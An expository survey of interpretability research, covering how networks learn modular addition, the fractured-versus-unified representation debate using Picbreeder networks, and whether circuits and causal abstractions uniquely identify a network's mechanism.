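Other researchers study the training process. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that a two-layer network with squared activations learns one frequency at a time, with a saddle point before each, much as a linear network learns one direction at a time. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron, which one dominates depends on their initial strengths and phases, and weight decay then removes the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that theories that start by splitting the weights into waves assume that waves matter. It tries to derive the waves from the training data instead.

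### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in architecture can lead a network to learn a different trigonometric algorithm. They call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found the clock. A second algorithm, which they call the pizza, appears when attention always gives both inputs the same weight. Attention then can't multiply the inputs, so the network works with the midpoint between their positions on the circle.

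The midpoints of all input pairs with the same correct answer lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer by identifying the line closest to a midpoint. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The scores equal the clock's scores multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, so they depend on how far apart the inputs are. With p = 7 and frequency 1, this factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 2, because 5 and 2 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre.

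Zhong and colleagues trained both kinds of transformer on arithmetic modulo 59 and used this difference to tell them apart. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's input weights, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75 percent. The network was right on 33 percent of pairs with that single circle and 91 percent with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention was right on every pair with three circles.

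In experiments that varied attention gradually from constant to ordinary, the learned algorithm switched sharply between pizza and clock as attention strength and network width changed. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves instead of circles.

### Two readings of networks that combine shuffles

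Addition modulo p is an example of a group operation, a rule for combining two elements into a third, where every element can be undone. Shuffles of three cards also form a group, in which the order of the shuffles matters. Each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a triangle, and so to a 2-by-2 matrix. A representation is a set of matrices that multiply the way the group's elements combine.

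Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the trigonometric explanation to such groups. They argue that a network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies these together with the matrix that undoes c, and uses the sum of the product's diagonal entries as c's score. For three cards, this sum is 2 if c is the right shuffle and 0 or −1 otherwise.

Stander and co-authors later proposed a different algorithm for networks trained on permutations of five and six items. In their reading, neurons respond to cosets, equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. If the permutations are shuffles of cards, one coset contains all the shuffles that send card 1 to position 2. A network can work out where two successive shuffles send card 1 using only where the first sends it and where the second sends the card in that position.

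The weights alone may not show which description is correct, because the two overlap. If we list which shuffles send card 1 to position 2 and subtract the list's average, the result is also a combination of entries from the triangle matrices. Neurons built from such lists would therefore look as if they used that representation. Morwani and colleagues prove that, for groups that meet certain conditions, each neuron of a maximum-margin network uses a single representation, which is consistent with both descriptions. To choose between them, researchers need to show how the network combines the neurons' outputs.

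### When are two algorithms the same?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by McCracken and co-authors, proposes that the different networks trained on modular addition share one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, for example, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder after division by 15.

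A prime p has no such factors, but waves can play a similar role. Modulo 113, a wave of frequency 14 repeats about every eight numbers, so it indicates roughly where the answer falls within a cycle of eight. Other frequencies give its position within cycles of different lengths, and a few of these approximate positions together identify the answer. The clock and pizza algorithms both fit this description, and the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p.

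Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of description.

| Level | What two networks must share | Example that agrees here but differs in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The answer to every sum | A lookup table and a clock |
| Strategy | Combining several periodic clues | A clock and a pizza |
| Operation | How they combine the two inputs | Two clocks from different random starts |
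| Frequencies | The same set of waves | Two clocks whose neurons have different phases |
| Weights | Every weight, apart from neuron order and scale | None |

The lower levels matter for predicting how a network fails when it is damaged. Damaging some of the circles in a pizza network causes errors mainly on inputs that are far apart, but a clock network doesn't have this weakness. Even two continuations of a single run can differ in their details. Janati and colleagues trained two copies of the same network separately, and each copy was perfectly accurate when using its own filtered activity but at chance when using the other's.

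Architecture also affects the number of frequencies a network learns. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that a transformer had 98.5 percent of its input-weight energy in five frequencies, compared with about 75 percent for two networks without attention. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) similarly reports that a network without attention learned waves at all frequencies, while a transformer learned only a few, and which ones depended on the random initialization.

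### Changing only the optimizer

Most comparisons of optimizers on this task measure how soon networks grok, but two studies from 2026 also inspect the trained networks. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers modulo 97 and changed only the optimizer for the hidden matrices, always using AdamW for the embeddings of the input numbers. The embeddings' energy was concentrated in a few frequencies when AdamW also trained the hidden matrices, but almost evenly spread when Muon did, with the largest singular value about a third as large. Muon without its step of equalizing singular values gave concentrated embeddings again, so this step seems to cause the difference.

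An even spread across frequencies doesn't show that Muon's solution is harder to read. Morwani and colleagues' maximum-margin network also uses all frequencies equally, but each of its neurons uses only one. Wang's measure averages over the whole embedding, so it would miss this structure.

Janati and colleagues analyzed the activity just before the output as a function of the two inputs, a and b. In matched runs modulo 113, this activity was spread over the equivalent of 326 wave patterns with Muon and 5 with AdamW. Patterns that depend only on a + b made up 28 percent of the power with Muon and 91 percent with AdamW. Disabling both Muon's normalization and its equalizing step reduced the equivalent number of patterns from 326 to 4.

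This is the best evidence so far that the optimizer changes how cleanly the circuit shows up in a network's activity. It agrees with the earlier finding that Muon learns weak directions along with strong ones. But it doesn't identify the algorithm in the Muon networks, because a lookup table would also have passed the filter test. The networks may contain a clock along with activity that doesn't affect the output, or they may compute the sum in another way. Neither study includes networks trained with SGD.

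Muon-like updates can also keep changing a network while its training loss barely moves. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports that 20 ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 31 went from zero to above 90 percent accuracy on new pairs while their training loss varied by less than 8 percent. The share of hidden activity that depends only on a + b rose from about 2 to 12 percent. Even in the maximum-margin network, that share is only 40 percent, because squaring the sum of two waves also produces other terms, such as one that depends on a − b. A low share alone therefore doesn't rule out a clean mechanism.

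### Why this task favours readability

Modular addition is symmetric under shifts. If a + b = c (mod p), the equation still holds when a and c both increase by 1. Sine and cosine waves suit this symmetry because shifting a wave changes only its phase. The weight norm is also unchanged when the numbers are shifted, so a preference for small norm naturally leads to wave-shaped weights. Few practical tasks are this symmetric.

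The task is also small enough to record every neuron's response to every input, and mathematicians already knew which waves to look for. This knowledge matters for modular multiplication, where earlier researchers reported that trained networks used all frequencies with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyzes a transformer using waves suited to multiplication. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents modulo 6. A simple wave in the exponents can look complicated when the numbers are in their usual order.

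Numbers are only a small part of a language model's data. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models with similar representations of numbers can differ in how those representations function. In models trained on addition from scratch, wave structure depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with one task and one circuit.

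### Would the shortest program use these waves?

The shortest program for the task in ordinary code adds the two numbers and takes the remainder, without using waves. Even a program limited to waves would need only one frequency. But modulo 113, a single frequency scores the right answer only 0.0015 higher than the best-scoring wrong one. Averaging the scores of all 56 frequencies increases this gap to about 1.01. A network with one frequency would need much larger weights to produce the same gap, so the extra frequencies help keep the weight norm small.

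Using fewer frequencies doesn't always make the description shorter. A program can cover all 56 frequencies with one instruction to repeat the same calculation for each. A program that uses only five must also specify which five, and picking out one of about 3.8 million possible sets takes about 22 bits. The transformer's five frequencies give a person fewer parts to inspect, but which five it uses depends on the random initialization and has nothing to do with addition.

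## Can two networks draw the same picture by very different means?

On modular addition, gradient descent can find an algorithm that people can read. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, describe a task where an orderly solution also exists but gradient descent does not find it. They compare pairs of networks that draw the same picture. One network in each pair came from a website where people bred pictures, and the other from ordinary training.

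### Networks that draw

Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The inputs are the pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates (x and y, from −1 to 1), its distance from the centre multiplied by 1.4, and a constant. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows the network's output across its entire range of inputs. Each hidden neuron also has one value per pixel, so researchers can display it as an image and see how the picture forms layer by layer.

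The networks mix several nonlinear functions, including sine waves and the bell-shaped curve 2e^(−x²) − 1. The bell curve has the same value, about 0.56, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Anything a network computes from this curve alone is therefore symmetric from left to right.

The website, Picbreeder, opened in 2008 and showed each user 15 pictures at a time. The user picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the next 15 by randomly changing the weights of the parents' networks and sometimes adding neurons or connections. Users could publish a picture for others to breed from. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull, although nobody had set a target.

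Evolved networks have irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers, so Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers by adding neurons that pass values along unchanged. They then took a network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. They call this training SGD, but every step used all 65,536 pixels, so random batches added no noise. The loss they describe is the squared error alone, without weight decay. The experiment therefore leaves out two of the influences that can push training towards simpler weights.

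The two networks draw the same skull using neurons that produce very different images. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the network has only 24 distinct neuron images. The trained network has many more, most of them irregular patchworks with fine detail that doesn't resemble a skull. Its images don't become symmetric until the output layer.

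### Fractured, entangled, unified, factored

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if a network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, such as separate machinery for the left and right halves of a face. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour also changes the trees behind them. A fractured entangled representation (FER) has both faults. The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

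The function |x| gives a small example of fracture. A network can compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), multiply each by its own weight, and add the results. If both weights are 1, the output is |x|, but raising one of them to 1.1 makes only one side steeper. A unified network adds the two parts and then multiplies the sum by a single weight, so changing that weight changes both sides equally.

A unified factored network isn't necessarily the shortest one. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed network for drawing a skull might have no separate control for opening the mouth, because a single still picture doesn't require one. Their ideal is therefore another meaning of "simple", which depends on both what the network computes now and how it could vary.

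The fractured entangled representation (FER) hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce FER. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent must produce it, and they expect the same problem with other methods that optimize for a single target.

### Changing one weight at a time

To test how the networks are organized, the researchers changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens the skull's mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the whole picture and usually breaks its symmetry.

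They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem without moving the fruit. In the trained network, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes FER more formally as a case where two representations agree on everything observed but disagree under intervention.

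The researchers chose the published examples by eye, picking the best from each network while trying to keep them representative. They released every sweep so others can check the selection, but they give no numerical score.

### Is the order there, but along other axes?

The trained network might be as orderly as the evolved one if its features lie along combinations of neurons, as they did in the copying network after its hidden layer was rotated. Kumar and colleagues first looked for such combinations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. Images of these directions looked slightly more organized than images of single neurons, but much less organized than the evolved network's images. Other choices of axes might work better.

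Their second test, which doesn't depend on finding the right axes, moved a random column of a weight matrix in a random direction. Rotating the layer leaves all directions equally likely, so a rotated copy of the evolved network would respond to these changes the same way as the original. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained skull became distorted. This is good evidence that the trained network isn't simply a rotated copy of the evolved one. It doesn't rule out a change of axes that also stretches some directions more than others, as in the cancelling version of the copying network.

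The mix of nonlinear functions could also have caused the disorder, so the researchers also trained networks that used only ReLU. Neurons in these networks showed skull shapes overlaid with fine, irregular patterns that cancelled out by the final layer. The disorder therefore doesn't depend on the unusual functions.

### How fair is the comparison?

The paper's evidence comes from three pictures, although Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune that found similar organization to be common in Picbreeder networks. A more serious problem is that breeding favoured the same property that the weight test measures. Each new generation came from random changes to the weights, and users kept the results they liked, so a line of descent was more likely to continue if small changes to its weights produced appealing variations. The other network's training did not reward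 this. The neuron images are more independent evidence, because users never saw them.

The networks also differed in their wiring. The evolved networks had few connections, while the trained ones could use every connection between neighbouring layers. When Kumar and colleagues trained the original sparse wiring from random weights, all three runs got stuck and failed to draw the skull. So we can't tell from the main comparison how much of the disorder comes from gradient descent and how much from the dense wiring it needed to succeed.

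Kumar and colleagues think the difference comes more from the order of discovery than from NEAT. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before any picture looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. A network trained directly on the skull has no comparable stage at which symmetry is the main thing to learn. NEAT alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley gave NEAT Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals.

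If human taste is essential, replacing the humans should change the networks. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder whose users are vision-language models, which process both images and text. The models tended to repeat the same choices and often published dozens of near copies. The researchers judged the human collection to be more diverse and refined, although a version with 1,000 simulated personalities scored slightly higher on one measure of variety (0.734 against 0.730). That version also published many noisy, unrecognizable patterns. The researchers studied the pictures and their ancestry but not the neurons, so it is still unknown whether breeding by models also produces UFR.

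### The step to language models

Kumar and colleagues treat a picture as an analogy for everything a language model can do. Some of their evidence for FER in language models comes from the models' answers. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used different procedures for the same sum, although the uneven results could have other causes.

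GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues say that it may have learned a single procedure, or that its separate procedures may have come to cover more cases. Inconsistent answers can therefore support the hypothesis, but since either explanation would produce consistent answers, testing it requires looking inside the models.

Kumar and colleagues cite studies that did this and found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of one general method. Some of these rules apply only within a certain range. A Claude model, for example, added 36 and 59 partly by estimating that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. This is more direct evidence of fracture than wrong answers are. But language models have no evolved counterpart, so they don't allow the comparison that makes the skull so striking.

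### Recovering some of the order by pruning

Two later experiments suggest that dense wiring is part of the problem. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's specialized wiring, reset the other weights to random values, and trained them with Adam. Many neuron images were symmetric, but the result was fragile and less orderly than the original.

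Their other method, similarity-based pruning, starts with an ordinary trained network rather than an evolved one. It compares the neuron images within each layer and, if two are similar enough, deletes one of the two neurons at random. It then retrains the remaining network and repeats. The similarity threshold is low (0.05 in a layer with 20 active neurons, on a scale where identical images score 1), so the method removes far more than duplicates. On the skull, it reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer and more symmetric patterns.

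The choice of which connections to keep matters, as well as the number kept. Do and colleagues compared their similarity-based pruning with three standard methods that pruned to a similar size. They added 0.5 to each nonzero weight in turn and asked a vision-language model to judge the new picture. The score is the share of weights for which the model answered "yes". The three standard methods scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. On the skull, similarity-based pruning scored 0.05 with Adam, 0.12 with Muon, and 0.18 when Muon equalized the singular values more precisely. The highest scores in the comparison, from 0.57 to 0.86, presumably belong to the original Picbreeder networks. Muon also fitted the picture more closely than Adam, and the researchers attribute its better scores to this closer fit.

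These scores are hard to interpret because the paper gives "yes" two meanings. In the main text, it means that the picture still shows the same object, but in the appendix's prompt, it means that the picture has changed in a meaningful way. A weight with almost no effect would get a "yes" under the first meaning and a "no" under the second.

The method is also very sensitive to depth. It worked for the skull with 12 layers, but with 11 or 13 the neuron images were disordered again. The best depth tends to be greater for images that compress poorly. Do and colleagues use this pattern to predict the best depth, but only to within about six layers, so they still have to search for it.

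They explain the sensitivity by arguing that well-organized solutions make up a shrinking share of all solutions as a network grows wider or deeper than necessary. In the main text, this share approaches 1 at the best size, which would leave almost no other solutions for training to find. But in an appendix table, it is only 0.0026 for a task with three parts. The argument may explain why large networks rarely end up organized, but not why training succeeds at the best size.

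A single network trained to draw all three pictures showed no such organization, even after pruning. This result counts against the possibility that Kumar and colleagues discuss, that more data might force a network to unify what it has learned. However, they had in mind many skulls, which share a structure, so three different objects are a weaker test.

### Rewarding regular neurons

Sheppard and colleagues keep the dense network and change its objective. They train a second network alongside it, called a unified factored organizer (UFO). The UFO is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. In one version, the UFO compresses the image of a single neuron from 65,536 pixel values to two numbers. The drawing network's loss includes the reconstruction error, so training favors neurons with regular images. The UFO learns only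 from the quarter of each image's pixels that it already reconstructs best, so that it doesn't adapt to irregular images.

With this addition, gradient descent produced butterfly networks with more symmetric neurons. The results varied with the random start, and both networks the researchers feature drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Many neurons in one of them had nearly the same image. That makes the network more regular but not fully unified, because a unified network would represent each pattern only once.

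Sheppard and colleagues measured the benefit in grokking, the delayed generalization seen in modular arithmetic. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using eight random starts for each method. With weight decay alone, the median run generalized after 98,000 steps. Adding the best UFO reduced this to 8,000 steps, a roughly 12-fold speed-up. This version compressed attention patterns (how strongly one position draws on another across all the problems) instead of neuron images.

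In control runs where the same UFO learned from all the patterns instead of the most regular ones, the median was 38,000 steps. When it kept its random starting weights, only one run in eight generalized within 150,000 steps. In another version, which compresses a whole layer's response to one problem, even a random UFO made grokking two to three times faster, so part of the benefit there may come just from forcing activity into fewer dimensions.

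Counting steps also leaves out the resources needed to train the UFO. The fastest version needs a fixed place in its input for every possible problem, which is impractical for language. The researchers didn't test whether the final algorithm is easier to read, and faster generalization doesn't show that it is.

### Do orderly networks forget less?

Networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose that FER is one cause. They retrained networks on one part of a picture, gradually changing that part and then changing it back. After 30 cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture.

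In four such tasks, including opening the skull's mouth, the Picbreeder networks forgot less than the trained ones, even though the researchers had searched many sizes, optimizers and nonlinear functions for the trained networks that forgot least. The advantage disappeared when the change didn't suit the evolved network's organization. For example, all the networks forgot badly after learning to draw an X on one side of the skull.

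The four changes came from varying weights in the evolved networks, which could have given those networks an advantage. So Lehman and Stanley used an image-editing model to create two new changes, a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved network again forgot less in the end, but it took between 26 and 67 cycles to pull ahead when measured by pixel error. Some other targets they tried worked less well.

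Networks trained from scratch on the evolved wiring forgot even more than the larger networks, so compact wiring alone doesn't explain the result. But adding spare neurons to the evolved networks increased forgetting in every task, and adding more increased it further. Orderly weights can therefore deteriorate under further gradient descent, especially when the network has spare capacity to fit new data in other ways.

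The test is also better at detecting entanglement than fracture. Lehman and Stanley ran a simpler version with the function |x|, retraining networks on positive inputs and testing them on negative ones. A network with entirely separate weights for the two sides would be fractured but would still do well, because training on one side would hardly affect the other.

Ordinary networks can gain some of the same protection. For one butterfly task, Lehman and Stanley used a penalty during initial training to encourage hidden neurons to respond alike to the left and right sides. This reduced later forgetting by 47 percent on average, whereas encouraging symmetry between top and bottom made forgetting worse. The method works only if someone already knows which regularity the network should represent.

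## How many explanations fit one trained network?

The evolved and trained skull networks have different weights, so we would expect them to need different explanations. But one network with fixed weights may also have more than one explanation. Two people could study the same network and describe different mechanisms that pass the same tests. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation fits the evidence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) points out that much research on circuits assumes something similar, that each function of a network has a unique or nearly unique mechanism.

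### Two ways to look for a mechanism

In 2025, Méloux and co-authors divided the methods of mechanistic interpretability into two strategies. In the first, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole, and then work out what each neuron in it does. They measure success by the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree, which is zero for a perfect circuit.

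The second strategy is to propose an algorithm and then try to locate it in the network. Suppose a network computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm first computes OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and AND, which is 1 if both are. It then returns 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. A mapping assigns each step to some of the network's neurons.

To test a mapping, researchers swap values between inputs. For example, they run the algorithm on (1, 0) but give the OR step the value it has for (0, 0), which changes the answer from 1 to 0. They then run the network on (1, 0) with its supposed OR neurons set to their activations for (0, 0), and check whether its answer also changes to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. An algorithm that passes is called a causal abstraction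 of the network.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and co-authors applied both strategies to networks small enough that they could check every candidate. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 perfect circuits, and each could be interpreted as a combination of logical operations in about 536 ways on average, so the first strategy produced more than 45,000 explanations. For the second strategy, the researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy and were minimal (included no unnecessary neurons).

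One circuit can have several explanations. Suppose two neurons in the first layer both compute x1 + x2, and later layers compute XOR from their average. Each neuron has the value 0, 1 or 2. It matches OR if we count any value above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. We could therefore say that the first neuron computes OR and the second AND, or the reverse.

Swapping values doesn't settle which explanation is right. For the input (1, 1), setting the first neuron to 0 should give the answer 0 if that neuron is the OR step, and 1 if it is the AND step. The average falls from 2 to 1, so the network answers 1, which suggests the first neuron is the AND step. But setting the second neuron to 0 has the same effect, which suggests the second is the AND step. A better description is that both neurons count how many inputs are 1.

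Several explanations can also be true at different levels. At a general level, for example, the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition both combine periodic features. But a difference in level can't reconcile two explanations that assign different functions to the same neuron at the same level.

In Méloux and co-authors' experiments, larger networks had more explanations. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but not reliably to one. A network trained on MNIST digits also had more than one circuit that reproduced its behaviour.

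Méloux and co-authors consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control a network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at useful interventions, from the ambitious search for complete mechanisms. Whether the reply works depends on what the explanation is used for. All 85 circuits predict the XOR network's outputs equally well, but someone using them to predict the effect of deleting a particular neuron may get different answers, because some circuits include that neuron and others don't.

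### Testing every subset of 12 neurons

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) did this in response to a demonstration by the company Goodfire. A language model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed 18 selected neurons, the model answered "Simba", whereas removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This shows that the selected group matters, but not how many of its neurons are necessary or whether removing other neurons could have the same effect.

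Yavuz used smaller models and questions that require two facts. One asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, so the model must identify Simba to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz then repeated the test with all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

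| Model | Questions tested | All 12 neurons changed the answer | Two non-overlapping subsets each changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never changed an answer, and the full selected group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Any two subsets of seven or eight neurons must overlap in a group of 12, so Llama and Gemma had no separate alternatives within the group for this question.

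Non-overlapping subsets of neurons that each changed the answer were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by how far the right answer's score exceeded the intermediate answer's. Such subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases when this lead was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 when it was 4 or more. In the other nine, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data.

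Simple addition could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons can reverse it, so the group contains two separate sets that each do so. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, so any two successful sets overlap. In Yavuz's data, a model that added up the neurons' individual effects and rescaled the total explained most of the variation between subsets. Two subsets that each change the answer may therefore be parts of one sum rather than two complete mechanisms.

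The results also apply only to the 12 selected neurons, and alternatives may exist outside that group. Yavuz identified non-overlapping subsets from the scores of the two answers, without checking the text the models produced.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass common tests without carrying information about the question. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a 0.6-billion-parameter model reduced its lead on questions about capital cities by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model needed the neurons to be active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything specific to Paris or Stockholm.

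### Why the smallest circuit doesn't settle the matter

Choosing the smallest working circuit can fail to single out one explanation, because several circuits can tie for smallest. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* tests a task in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "Ana and Ben went home, and Ben handed the keys to" with the right name. The paper reports two perfectly accurate circuits that meet the usual quality criteria, but only 4.1 percent of the parts found in either circuit appear in both.

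The smallest circuit can also be a poor description of what the network does. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the sum of two identical neurons exceeds 0.5, and each neuron contributes 1. Either neuron alone is enough, so there are two smallest circuits with one neuron each. Neither circuit includes the addition that the full network performs. Someone who relied on one of them would wrongly expect the answer to change if its neuron were deleted.

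When two candidate circuits are the same size, researchers usually compare their faithfulness, which is how closely each circuit reproduces the full model's output when they replace the signals from outside the circuit with zeros, averages, or activations from another prompt. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a higher faithfulness score indicates a better circuit.

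They compared faithfulness with behaviour on new prompts, which for most tasks meant how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They first swapped some parts of published circuits for others, keeping the size constant. When they measured faithfulness by replacing activations with those from other prompts, the altered circuit with the higher score did worse on new prompts in 4.4 to 7.8 percent of pairs, depending on the language-model task. When they used zeros instead, this rose to 53.4 percent on a task about comparing years. In those pairs, the higher-scoring circuit did worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

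Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that four automatic search methods had found in pretrained language models. When faithfulness was measured using activations from other prompts, the circuit with the higher score did worse on the behavioural test in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs. These errors were small on average, between 0.9 and 2 percentage points depending on the search method. Some disagreement between the two measures is unavoidable, because the faithfulness score compares all the output probabilities and the behavioural test checks only the final answer.

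The researchers attribute many of the errors to the replaced signals. Replacing the input that a circuit normally receives from the rest of the network changes how the circuit itself behaves. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly on two sets of prompts, and restored some of the original signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, on both new prompts and those used to choose the signals. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of excluded connections was enough.

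The experiment supports their explanation, but it has limits. The researchers could try up to 50 restorations for each pair, and the restored signals may supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute by itself. The behavioural test was also artificial, because it ran the circuits with signals from other prompts. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its actual mechanism.

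### A flexible enough translation fits any algorithm

When researchers propose an algorithm first, its steps may not line up with single neurons. They therefore usually use an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, before swapping values. For example, a rotation would recover the two separate inputs in the rotated version of the copying network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

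They proved that some such map then aligns a network perfectly with any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as the set of all finite texts does.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
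- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result is possible. If every input produces different activations, a complicated map can identify the input from them and calculate the algorithm's intermediate values. After a swap, the map can produce activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. Because the map itself computes the algorithm, a successful swap is little evidence of how the network normally computes its answer. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

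The theorem doesn't show that anyone can find such a map from limited data, so the researchers also tried to learn one. They used the task with two names and an algorithm that checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. A flexible nonlinear map reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. It also reached high accuracy on small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

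One reply is to use stricter criteria. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, accuracy rose roughly in step with a 410-million-parameter model's ability to do the task. With the most flexible map, accuracy was near perfect throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. The linear test therefore seems more informative here, but it assumes that the model represents the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that models represent some concepts nonlinearly, and they see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

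Testing on new data also helps. The flexible map failed on sentences with names that weren't in the data used to fit it. A successful alignment on new names would be better evidence of a real mechanism, but it wouldn't prove that the mechanism is the only one, because it can't distinguish two algorithms that make the same prediction for every swap tested.

### How hard is it to find the best circuit?

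Even if everyone agreed on what counts as the best circuit, finding it could take too long. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, but a layer of 1,024 neurons has about 1.8 × 10^308. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any method could always find the best circuit without searching through most of the subsets.

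In a network made of ordinary layers of neurons, deciding whether a circuit below a given size reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is quick to check, but a method that always answered the question quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may require searching through all the inputs.

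Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem stays hard even when the network's depth is limited, and that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Counting the circuits that work is also hard, so in general we can't expect to find out quickly how many explanations of this kind a network has.

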